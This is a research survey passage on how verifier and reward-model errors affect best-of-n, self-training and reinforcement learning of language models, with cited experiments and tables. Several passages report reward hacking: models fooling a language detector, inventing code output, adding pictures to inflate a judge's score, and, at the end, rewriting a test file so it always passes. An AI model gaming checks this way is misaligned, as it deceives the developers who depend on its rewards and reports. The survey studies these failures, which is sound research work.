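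*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a matched comparison. It uses one reward model for best-of-16 selection, PPO and repeated self-training, all with models derived from the open language model LLaMA-7B. In its form of self-training, the model writes a batch of answers to a prompt, often 16, trains for one step on the highest-scoring answer, and starts again.

A second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, scored the results. Best-of-16 beat some of the trained models. But when training began from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, both PPO and self-training scored clearly higher than best-of-16, and self-training scored highest. This fits the theory that many rounds of selection amount to best-of-n with a much larger n. Self-training was also more reliable. In searches over training settings, 85% of its runs raised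 the reward, compared with 15% for PPO.

A higher reward did not always mean better answers. Without a KL penalty, self-training reached the highest rewards, but the model gave nearly the same response to different prompts. The trained models' habits included needless apologies, claims to work in a technology company's support team, and platitudes at the end of every answer. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower, but the answers stayed almost as varied as the base model's.

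This penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one in reinforcement learning, so it punishes the model for abandoning answers that the base model would give. In principle, that has the same effect as mixing the base model's unselected answers into the training data. A coefficient of 0.35 corresponds to about 26% unselected answers, far less than the 94% that the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues requires for 16 candidates. The penalty preserved variety throughout these runs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would over many more rounds.

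The starting model mattered as much as the method. The researchers had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and calculated a chess-style rating for each of eight models. Self-training from the instruction-following model earned the highest rating. Self-training from plain LLaMA with the same reward model also raised the reward, but the resulting model was over-optimised and rated well below simpler fine-tuned models. Both PPO models also rated well below them. GPT-4's judgments were not fully consistent, though. The top-rated model lost in direct comparison to a simpler model, which lost to a third, which lost to the top-rated model.

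The result against best-of-16 warrants more caution than the ratings because it depends on the second reward model. Mukobi and colleagues report that their two reward models tended to give the same answer similar scores. Training them on different prompts kept the test data separate but could not ensure that they made different mistakes, so some of self-training's lead over best-of-16 may come from errors they shared.

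## Experiments that insert known errors into the verifier

The reward models in the experiments so far already had errors, so when quality fell, researchers could only infer which error caused it. A researcher can instead start with a nearly exact verifier, add a known amount of error and keep everything else the same. Any difference in the result then comes from the added error. Most of these experiments use pass-or-fail verdicts, so the errors are false positives and false negatives.

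### Self-training with a fixed share of wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test of self-training. They used APPS, a collection of competitive-programming problems, and counted an answer as right if it passed every hidden unit test. These tests check a program's output on set inputs. The base model, a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned briefly on 300 reference solutions, solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first try.

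The researchers built five training sets, each with 1,300 of the model's own answers to the same problems. To lower a set's precision, they replaced some of its right answers with wrong ones. They then fine-tuned the model on each set with 23 random seeds. The last column of the table shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision.

| Precision of the training set | Gain on held-out problems (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
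|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

A training set with half its answers correct therefore brings about half the gain. If the errors had averaged out, as the earlier argument suggested random errors might, this set would have kept most of the gain. There was also no threshold beyond which training made the model worse, since even the set with 75% wrong answers improved it. The researchers didn't give the wrong answers any common feature, so the table shows the effect of the model's ordinary mistakes, not of a systematic error.

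Wrong answers lowered the gain directly, not only by taking the place of right ones. In a set of 944 right answers, replacing a quarter with wrong answers lowered the gain by 2.17 points, whereas replacing the same quarter with second copies of the remaining right answers caused no measurable loss. Removing that quarter without replacing it lowered the gain by 0.91 points, a loss that could be due to chance, even though that run also had a quarter fewer training steps.

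Some wrong answers are more useful for training than others. In another comparison with 1,300 answers per set, training on right answers raised accuracy by 5.15 points. Answers that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.11 points. Answers that failed at least one test and only had to be valid code left first-try accuracy unchanged, but reduced the share of problems the model could solve within eight tries from 41.5% to 38.3%. This drop would hurt a developer who planned to use best-of-n with the trained model, and a test of single answers wouldn't reveal it.

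### False positives cost more than false negatives

The same researchers compared false positives and false negatives directly. They drew 48 answers per problem and built training sets of 944 answers, keeping the number of answers to each problem the same across sets. Making a quarter of the answers false positives lowered accuracy by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the right answers to every problem, as a verifier with many false negatives would, changed accuracy by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to +0.63. A set with half as many false positives and some false negatives lowered accuracy by 0.87 points, about what its false positives alone would predict.

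False negatives were harmless here because another correct answer to the same problem can usually replace one the verifier rejects. They only require the developer to draw more samples.

This holds only if the verifier accepts some right answers to each problem. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write executable verifiers for agents' tasks, found that 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every answer to their task. Such a verifier removes the whole task from the training set, and drawing more samples can't restore it.

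Zhou and colleagues also varied how many answers they drew per problem, again keeping the size of the training set fixed. With the strict filter, which kept only answers that passed every test, going from eight answers to 32 added 1.62 points. With the partial filter, which kept answers that passed at least half of the tests but not all, the same increase added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The strict filter with eight answers beat the partial filter with 32 by 1.78 points.

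More samples help a strict filter because they include right answers to problems that the model seldom solves. The partial filter excludes right answers by design, so extra samples supply only more near misses. A realistic lenient filter would accept both right answers and near misses. The researchers tried one that accepted every answer passing at least half of the tests, and it came within 0.98 points of the strict filter. The search experiment therefore probably overstates the harm from a moderately lenient verifier.

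### A lenient check on computer games

The second experiment by Zhou and colleagues used a check that real developers might choose. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete game projects for the Godot game engine from short descriptions. The strict check required a project to launch without errors. The lenient check only required the engine to open the project and quit normally, which it often does even when the game's scripts are broken. Of 888 projects, 887 passed the lenient check and 73 passed the strict one.

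Before self-training, 8.8% of the model's projects for unfamiliar types of game launched cleanly. One round of self-training on 67 projects that had passed the strict check raised this to 13.6%, but a round on 67 that had passed only the lenient check left it at 8.6%, because 54 of those 67 were broken.

With the strict check, three rounds raised the rate to 42.2%. A game can launch and still be poor, so the researchers also had a separate judge read the code and decide whether it matched the description. The share of projects that launched and matched rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. The result comes from only 25 held-out tasks, but the model improved on all of them.

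### How false positives limit best-of-n

The evidence on best-of-n comes from verifiers with naturally occurring errors, which researchers measured by comparing the verifiers with a more accurate check. As calculated earlier, the accuracy of best-of-n with a pass-or-fail verifier levels off at the verifier's precision.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies verifier errors on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It uses HumanEval's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the true reward. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Several of these models would not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

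They also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program does damage. A right program earned 1 point, an accepted wrong one cost c points, and giving no answer earned nothing. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if the precision on the problems still unsolved is above

c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, precision has to exceed 80%. Stroebl and colleagues found that at this cost the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. The models solved the easy problems in the first few attempts, and an accepted answer to one of the remaining hard problems is more likely to be wrong.

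Precision also depends on which model does the checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 language models judge one another's answers on nine benchmarks. They defined a verifier's gain as its precision minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. In tests on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, this difference predicted the actual improvement well.

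Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from a different model family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the answers it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training the models to reason made them better at solving problems but also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues studied only inference, but the same bias should matter in self-training, because a model that filters its own training data would tend to keep examples of the mistakes it already makes.

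A verifier's errors lower accuracy more in best-of-n than in one round of self-training. If the verifier's precision falls by ten points, the accuracy of accepted answers in best-of-n also falls by ten points. In the APPS experiment, the same fall in precision lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new problems by only about 0.7 points. Self-training similarly reduced the benefit of accurate verification. A perfect verifier would make every accepted answer right in best-of-n, but fine-tuning on perfectly filtered answers raised accuracy from 20.4% to only about 28%. This comparison covers only one round of self-training, with errors that have no common feature.

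### When the verifier supplies the reward

In filtered fine-tuning, a false negative only leaves a right answer out of the training set, but in reinforcement learning it penalises that answer. GRPO, for example, draws a group of answers to one prompt, then makes answers with rewards above the group average more likely and those below it less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

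If a model being trained with GRPO gives eight right answers, an exact verifier accepts all eight and the model doesn't change. A verifier that rejects a quarter of right answers at random will reject at least one of the eight about 90% of the time, and GRPO then pushes the model away from a right answer. A verifier that only makes false positives also leaves the model unchanged, since there are no wrong answers for it to accept.

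Zhou and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated their experiment with GRPO on 50 problems of medium difficulty. One verifier accepted a quarter of wrong answers, and another rejected a quarter of right ones. The table shows averages over eight runs.

| Verifier | Groups with no learning signal | True reward of the model's answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 48.8% | 0.696 |
| 25% false positives | 36.7% | 0.629 |
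| 25% false negatives | 14.1% | 0.608 |

With false negatives, the model received a signal from many more groups, but much of it was wrong. The two faulty verifiers produced quite different training signals even though they had the same difference between t and f, the shares of right and wrong answers that they accept. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, that difference determines whether GRPO learns. On held-out problems, false negatives appeared to do 1.90 points more damage than false positives, but the interval ran from 5.08 points more to 0.96 points less, so the experiment doesn't settle which error is worse for the final model.

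Evidence from real tests is consistent with these results. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a set of software-repair tasks from GitHub. They found that 55% of the tasks they judged had a test that could reject a correct repair, for example because it called an internal function that the task description never mentioned. They used GRPO to train a nine-billion-parameter model on 512 of the original tasks, and separately on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks.

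False positives were also common in the audited tasks, making up about 26% of the distinct repairs that passed. Adding tests that caught a quarter of them made no detectable difference to the trained model, but those tests lowered the share of false positives only to about 21%. Many of the audited tasks were not in the original set, so the experiment shows the benefit of replacing badly labelled tasks, not exactly how much harm each false negative does.

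### Random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning

Most experiments that compare random with systematic errors have used reinforcement learning, so they apply only indirectly to self-training. Their results depend strongly on the pattern of the errors.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied random verifier errors on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems with three unit tests each. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for the whole group of answers with probability p. The average score of an eight-billion-parameter model stayed within one point of the error-free result at every rate they tried up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. At 40%, its peak score was about eight points lower. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the data are consistent with a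 loss of almost three points.

Reversing all the results for a group reverses the update that GRPO makes from it. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, the average update is therefore the correct one multiplied by

1 − 2p

With 20% errors, the model still learns in the right direction, but at 60% of full strength. At 50%, the correct and reversed updates cancel out. This kind of error is also comparatively mild. At a 10% error rate, Plesner and colleagues recorded lower scores when they reversed results separately for each answer, though they ran those settings only once or twice.

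They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. This looks like over-optimisation, although each judge was used in only one run.

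Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, inserted systematic errors as well as random ones. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which training with an exact verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. There, one model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language, and both then learned the arithmetic.

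Systematic false positives were more dangerous, and the damage depended on the feature that triggered them. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it but still mostly calculated correctly. Their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with an error-free verifier. When the trigger was "python", the models learned to write Python code and then invent its output, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

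The outcome depends on how common the trigger phrase is before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. Egashira and colleagues measured both for many three-token phrases and repeated the experiment with them. Common phrases that appeared in worse answers led to collapse, while common phrases that appeared in better answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers tended to die out.

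The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct number, whether too high or too low, and accuracy plateaued. Another version accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number. It produced fewer false positives at the start but gave worse results, probably because it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

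Natural false positives can be much less harmful than inserted ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models with GRPO on MBPP, using either the original tests or a stronger set of about 100 tests per problem. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, so the errors didn't average out as random noise would. They inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the main model scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out problems than it did when trained with the stronger tests, and a loss above 0.75 points was unlikely.

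The false positives in that experiment didn't become more common during training. The base model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and in the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different. Unlike "python", such errors probably don't give a model a single trick that it can learn and apply everywhere. A larger model, or one trained for longer, could still find one.

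### From a trigger word to filtered self-training

Egashira and colleagues didn't test filtered fine-tuning, but a calculation shows how a systematic false positive could affect it differently from best-of-n. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to every prompt contain a trigger, and the verifier always accepts these answers even though they are all wrong. The other 90% are ordinary attempts, which the verifier classifies correctly. If 22% of the ordinary attempts are right, the model's overall accuracy is about 20%.

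Best-of-n with many samples would return a right answer two thirds of the time, because 20 of every 30 answers the verifier accepts are right. Fine-tuning on the accepted answers would give the same result if the model imitated them perfectly. However, a real model may copy their style more easily than their accuracy. If fine-tuning changes only how often the model uses the trigger, and its ordinary attempts are still right 22% of the time, triggered answers rise from 10% of all answers to 33% after one round, 69% after two and 91% after three. Accuracy falls from 20% to 15%, 7% and 2% over the same rounds.

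The same verifier would then more than triple accuracy in best-of-n but ruin the model in self-training. The calculation assumes that training teaches the model no arithmetic, so it is a worst case. It shows why self-training is more vulnerable than best-of-n when a trick that passes the verifier is easier to learn than the task.

### Stricter filters and other remedies

The APPS results suggest that filtered fine-tuning works better with a verifier that has few false positives, even if it rejects many right answers. Gupta and Joshi collect two examples that show how much the choice of verifier can matter. One language model used as a maths verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

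If 20% of the base model's answers were right, the first verifier would have a precision of about 38% and the second about 88%. By the proportional rule from APPS, fine-tuning would keep about 38% of the possible gain with the first and 88% with the second. The second would need about three times as many samples. Real differences could be smaller, because the error rates come from different tests and AceMath's wrong answers were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot.

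Best-of-n benefits from a strict verifier for the same reason as filtered fine-tuning, as long as the system can keep sampling or give no answer. Strictness is riskier in reinforcement learning because each false negative can penalise a right answer, so a verifier that suits filtered fine-tuning may provide poor rewards.

A developer could also require several judges to agree. Two judges that each accept 10% of wrong answers would both accept only 1% of them if their mistakes were independent. Shared mistakes make this less effective, as they do for ensembles of reward models. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

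Another remedy is to occasionally use an exact verifier that takes more resources to run. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth training step, it largely fixed the runs that would otherwise have plateaued, but only slowed the collapses. Preventing the collapses took an exact verifier at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

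Discarding every answer that fails can also waste useful material, particularly when answers are long. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a software agent's attempts to repair code. The attempts came from an existing dataset rather than from the model itself, so this was not self-training. After fine-tuning on 5,000 successful attempts, the model solved 30.9% of the test tasks. Adding 5,000 failed attempts lowered this to 28.5%. When a second language model marked the harmful steps in the failed attempts and training skipped those steps, the result rose to 32.2%.

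Applying the same filter to the successful attempts as well reduced the score to 29.4%. In a sample labelled by people, only 60% of the steps that the language model marked as harmful were harmful. Removing bad steps from the failed attempts helped enough to make up for losing some good ones, but the successful attempts had less to gain. Fine-tuning on failed attempts alone raised the score from 7% to about 28%. In the APPS experiment, by contrast, training on the model's own wrong answers helped only when they were near misses. The proportional rule may therefore not hold when the training answers come from another system.

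### What changes with graded scores

The wrong answers in the APPS training sets were ordinary failures. A graded reward model would instead select the wrong answers it overrates most. The proportional rule gives the harm done by a known share of wrong answers, but it can't predict how that share changes as selection on graded scores gets stronger.

When scores are graded, the size of an error also matters. A small bonus for a harmful feature changes the order of answers only when their scores are close, but a large bonus can put a bad answer above every good one.

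Zhou and colleagues found such a bonus in the visual judge that normally scores the game-building benchmark. Replacing plain coloured shapes with ready-made pictures multiplied the judge's art score by 1.8, although the game's code was unchanged. Randomly chosen pictures raised the score as much as relevant ones. The researchers used the launch check instead of this judge, so their results don't show how quickly a model would have learned to add pictures through self-training.

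An experiment could start with an accurate graded reward and add a bonus of known size for one harmless-looking feature. Researchers would use the altered reward for both best-of-n and fine-tuning, with the same base model and the same n. They would vary the size of the bonus and how often the base model shows the feature to find when each method begins to favor the feature over quality.

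## Studies of repeated rounds and of effects beyond the selected answers

In theory, the effects of selection build up over several rounds of self-training. But repeated fine-tuning might also change a model without any selection, for example if small copying errors all pushed it in the same direction. An experiment without a reward model can show how much repetition alone changes the model.

### Repeated fine-tuning without selection

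Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran such an experiment. They first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples to give it a trait, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism. This model answered prompts, mostly requests for personal advice, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers without selecting among them. They repeated this for several cycles. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the rating rose at least 15 points above that of the first trained model.

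In most runs the trait faded or stayed level. With enough training examples, a mystical, effusive tone lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing stronger. In a variant where the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

The exceptions were not robust to small changes. A model that had learned superstitious optimism from 24 examples became more superstitious over the cycles, but with 26 examples the trait had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. The researchers also took one of the runs that had amplified this trait and repeated it ten times with the same first model and new random seeds, and the trait did not increase in any of the repeats. Amplification also tended to make the answers incoherent, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

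The theory of perfect imitation predicts this outcome, since a model that copies an unselected sample of its own answers keeps giving the same answers in the same proportions. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar loop in their game-building experiment but kept only games that launched, and the launch rate rose nearly fivefold in three rounds. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but they suggest that selection, rather than repetition, makes a model change steadily in one direction.

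Roe and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected one from the original model. Nobody judged the answers, so the setup imitates users who always like the newest model best. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The answers stayed fairly coherent, but the sentences became very short.

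When each cycle restarted from the original model, this growth occurred only with a large training set and a constant learning rate, and it stopped after the second cycle.

Restarting doesn't remove the pressure that DPO applies, though. If DPO training reached its mathematical optimum, it would multiply each answer's probability under the starting model, before rescaling, by

(probability under the previous model / probability under the original model)^(1/β)

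where β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point. With β = 0.1, a value the researchers used in some runs, an answer twice as common in the previous model as in the original would gain a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, even after a restart. The traits didn't grow like this, so training must have stopped far short of the optimum. With longer training, restarts might protect less well.

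In reward-weighted self-training, as in continual DPO, a reward model that favours sycophantic answers would push the model toward sycophancy every round. But self-training only raises the probability of the answers it keeps, whereas DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers, so the DPO results can't show how fast a trait would grow in self-training. The study also used small training sets and based its ratings on 12 questions per trait.

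### Repeated selection without errors

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can narrow the range of a model's outputs. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write small programs that transform text, such as names or dates, to match a few examples. An interpreter ran each program and checked its output exactly. In each round, the model trained on those of its programs that also worked on examples it had not seen.

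On the easier of two test sets, the share of tasks the model could solve within eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points in the first round and 2.3 points in the second. On the harder set, it rose by 3.2 and then 3.9 points. In all four independent training runs, the trained model solved more tasks than the base model within eight attempts, but the base model solved more within 64 attempts.

Self-training had made the model more likely to write programs it could already write occasionally, and less likely to write some rarer ones. A user with an exact verifier and enough computing power for 64 samples would therefore do better with the original model. The loss of rare answers also matters when the reward model is flawed, because a developer who later corrects the reward model needs good answers for it to select.

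### Refreshing the reward model

If the reward model stays fixed, every round selects for the same mistakes. A developer can instead collect new comparisons between the latest model's answers and train a new reward model on them before the next round.

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much this would help. In one run with a single reward model, the gold score changes by d × (α − β × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with a fresh reward model, the total is

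k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The new reward models therefore add β × d × log k to the gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the values from the earlier illustration, the gold score in a single run peaks at a distance of about 20, with a gain of about 5. Four rounds covering the same total distance would gain about 12.

This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when k is large, because the curve is unreliable at very short distances. They also noted that refreshing the reward model leaves the α term unchanged. A new reward model can correct errors that appear as the answers move away from the old training data, but its scores may be as noisy as the old model's.

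*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this process with small models and instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy with 70 million parameters on these choices, then trained the language model against it with PPO for 6,000 steps.

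In the first round, the gold score fell sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, with the language model restarted each round, the gold score stayed positive at similar divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. However, most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

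Diminishing gains are consistent with the formula, in which going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. But the experiment didn't test the formula directly, because every round ran for the full number of steps instead of covering a share of a fixed distance.

Wolf and colleagues also tested ways of using the comparisons from earlier rounds, and pooling all of them worked best. Part of this advantage probably comes from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the newest set alone. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did clearly better than those from the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger training set.

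The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With the smallest proxies, averaging their scores worked no better than using the newest one alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

The remaining over-optimisation may partly reflect errors that all the reward models shared, since each new proxy started from the same pretrained model.

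### Undoing earlier rounds

A new reward model doesn't remove what the language model learned from the old one. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared three starting points for each round. Restarting from the model as it was before any reinforcement learning was the most reliable. When training continued from the previous round's model, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has few alternatives to learn from.

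They also tried a compromise, starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. This improved the average gold score steadily but couldn't recover runs that had over-optimised badly. Restarting also makes the language model lose everything it learned in earlier rounds, so it has to learn it again from the new reward model.

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer can replace the reward model without retraining the model, and the improvement applies from the next question. In the earlier exploit example, if the new reward model ranks the exploit below every ordinary answer, best-of-512 almost never returns it.

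For a model trained by repeated best-of-8, recovery depends on when the developer makes the change:

| Rounds with the flawed reward model | Share of exploits | Corrective rounds needed to bring it below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | Not feasible |

After three rounds, a batch of eight answers seldom consists entirely of exploits, so one round with the corrected reward model nearly eliminates exploits. After five rounds, fewer than one answer in 100 trillion is still ordinary, so no realistic amount of sampling would find one to train on. The table assumes perfect imitation. A real model might recover more easily if it can generalise from good answers to other prompts, or less easily if it has lost variety in other ways.

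Restarting from the base model works at any stage, but in self-training the developer also has to discard the later models' answers, or the restarted model could learn the exploit from them again. Wolf and colleagues could keep their later models' answers because they used them only to train the reward model.

### Loops whose judge has blind spots

A developer can correct a reward model only after noticing that something is wrong, which is difficult if every measurement comes from that model.

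Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a system in which a cheap model answers each question and a verifier checks the answer. If the verifier rejects it, a stronger model supplies a replacement. The researchers fine-tuned the cheap model on these replacements, hoping it would need less help. The verifier's mistakes still determine which questions enter the training set, although this isn't self-training, because the training answers come from the stronger model.

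In one test, a model with seven billion parameters answered grade-school maths problems and GPT-4o-mini checked its answers. Judged by GPT-4o-mini, about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong, with little change from round to round. Judged by the answer key, the error rate was between 14% and 32%, whereas without fine-tuning it stayed near 13%. Fine-tuning had therefore made the system worse, and GPT-4o-mini's checks did not detect this.

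The verifier's blind spots probably didn't cause the decline itself. The training set contained only rejected questions, with answers in another model's style, and continued training eventually broke the cheap model's output format. The test used only one training seed, but the gap between 3% and at least 14% is much larger than Rajput and colleagues would expect from chance differences between runs.

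The same verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. The verifier's false-positive rate may therefore rise as self-training improves a model.

Precision can still improve in that case, because the model makes fewer mistakes overall. Suppose the verifier always accepts 90% of right answers. If the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% while the false-positive rate rises from 12% to 55%, the precision of accepted answers rises from 88% to 94%. But the remaining errors would be harder to find.

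On hard maths problems, the stronger verifiers GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted only 5% to 9% of wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct answers, since it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Rejecting a correct answer means paying for the stronger model in the cheap-model system, while in filtered self-training it mostly means drawing more samples.

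Rajput and colleagues could not get the cheap model to improve, so they simulated a training loop in which the model does improve. They trained a small classifier for eight rounds with a verifier that accepted every answer in one region of the input space. When the classifier trained only on corrections, the share of wrong answers reaching users fell from 33% to 25%. When it also trained on its own accepted answers, the share fell only to 30%. The verifier's estimate of this share was about 5% in both cases. Training on accepted answers therefore reinforced some mistakes, although the classifier still improved overall. The region where the verifier accepted everything was large and fixed, so these figures don't predict the damage in a real language model.

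### When a model judges itself

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement tended to be stronger when the judge was more reliable. They ranked formal verifiers highest and a model's assessment of its own work lowest.

A model can assess its own answers by majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the same problem many times, and training rewards every answer that agrees with the most common one. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can reinforce a mistake. Suppose 18 of 32 answers share the same mistake and 10 are right. Training with GRPO makes the mistake more likely and the right answer less likely, so the wrong majority is usually larger the next time.

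They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way on 40 competition problems and checked all 38,400 rewards against the true answers. There were 14,571 false positives and only 221 false negatives, so just 52% of the rewarded answers were right. Training still raised the accuracy of a single answer from 12% to 49%, but the trained model solved only 50% of the problems even with 32 attempts at each. It answered about half correctly almost every time and never solved the others.

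The model was capable of solving most of those other problems, because training with the true answers brought its single-answer accuracy to 88% and let it solve 95% of the problems within 32 attempts. Using a majority vote only to choose an answer at inference would also have returned wrong answers, but the model could still have produced the right ones for a better judge to select.

Shen and colleagues reduced these errors with a second model, trained on a limited set of problems with known answers. This model checks the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If neither passes, no answer receives a reward. On the 40 problems, false positives fell to 1,085 while false negatives rose to 2,956, and the trained model solved 75% of the problems within 32 attempts. The method improved single-answer accuracy in all nine combinations of models and tests. In the one combination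 they repeated with three training seeds, it averaged 60.0%, compared with 55.4% for majority voting and 64.7% for training with the true answers. The researchers tested each model on the problems it had trained on, so these results don't show how well the gains carry over to new problems.

In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own answers and trains on the preferences those scores imply, so the judge changes with the model. *CREAM* (2024) tests this with Llama-3. Plain self-rewarding calculates the scores from the model's own probabilities, and a variant asks the model to grade its answers. The CREAM method relies less on preferences when the model's judgments are inconsistent between rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent before self-rewarding and after each of two rounds. GSM8K contains maths problems, and the other benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of science and common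 sense.

| Benchmark | Before | Plain self-rewarding | Grading prompt | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4 | 78.0 → 77.5 | 78.5 → 79.0 | 81.0 → 81.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 86.8 | 87.8 → 87.2 | 84.6 → 83.8 | 88.9 → 89.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.1 | 80.4 → 81.2 | 76.8 → 76.3 | 80.9 → 83.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 87.8 → 87.3 | 80.4 → 80.2 | 88.0 → 90.2 |
| SIQA | 69.5 | 71.0 → 70.4 | 67.8 → 66.6 | 69.8 → 72.1 |

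Plain self-rewarding raised accuracy on four benchmarks in the first round, then lost part of the gain on three of them in the second. Most of these changes are about one point or less and could be due to chance. The grading prompt lowered accuracy on four benchmarks in the first round and slightly further in the second. CREAM raised accuracy on all five benchmarks in both rounds. However, a consistency check can't detect a misjudgment that the model repeats every round.

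Self-judgment can also preserve mistakes when the weights never change. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was overall, the researchers found the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had written it.

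The models then revised their answers over five turns, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the model, and at most 6% ended up correct. These errors didn't persist beyond the conversation because the weights stayed the same, but fine-tuning on the approved answers could have carried them over to other questions.

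### Effects outside the selected answers

Fine-tuning, unlike best-of-n, can also change how a model behaves on tasks that the reward model never saw.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied this with a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that tests the solution, and it can edit both. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the arithmetic is right. The model can therefore cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

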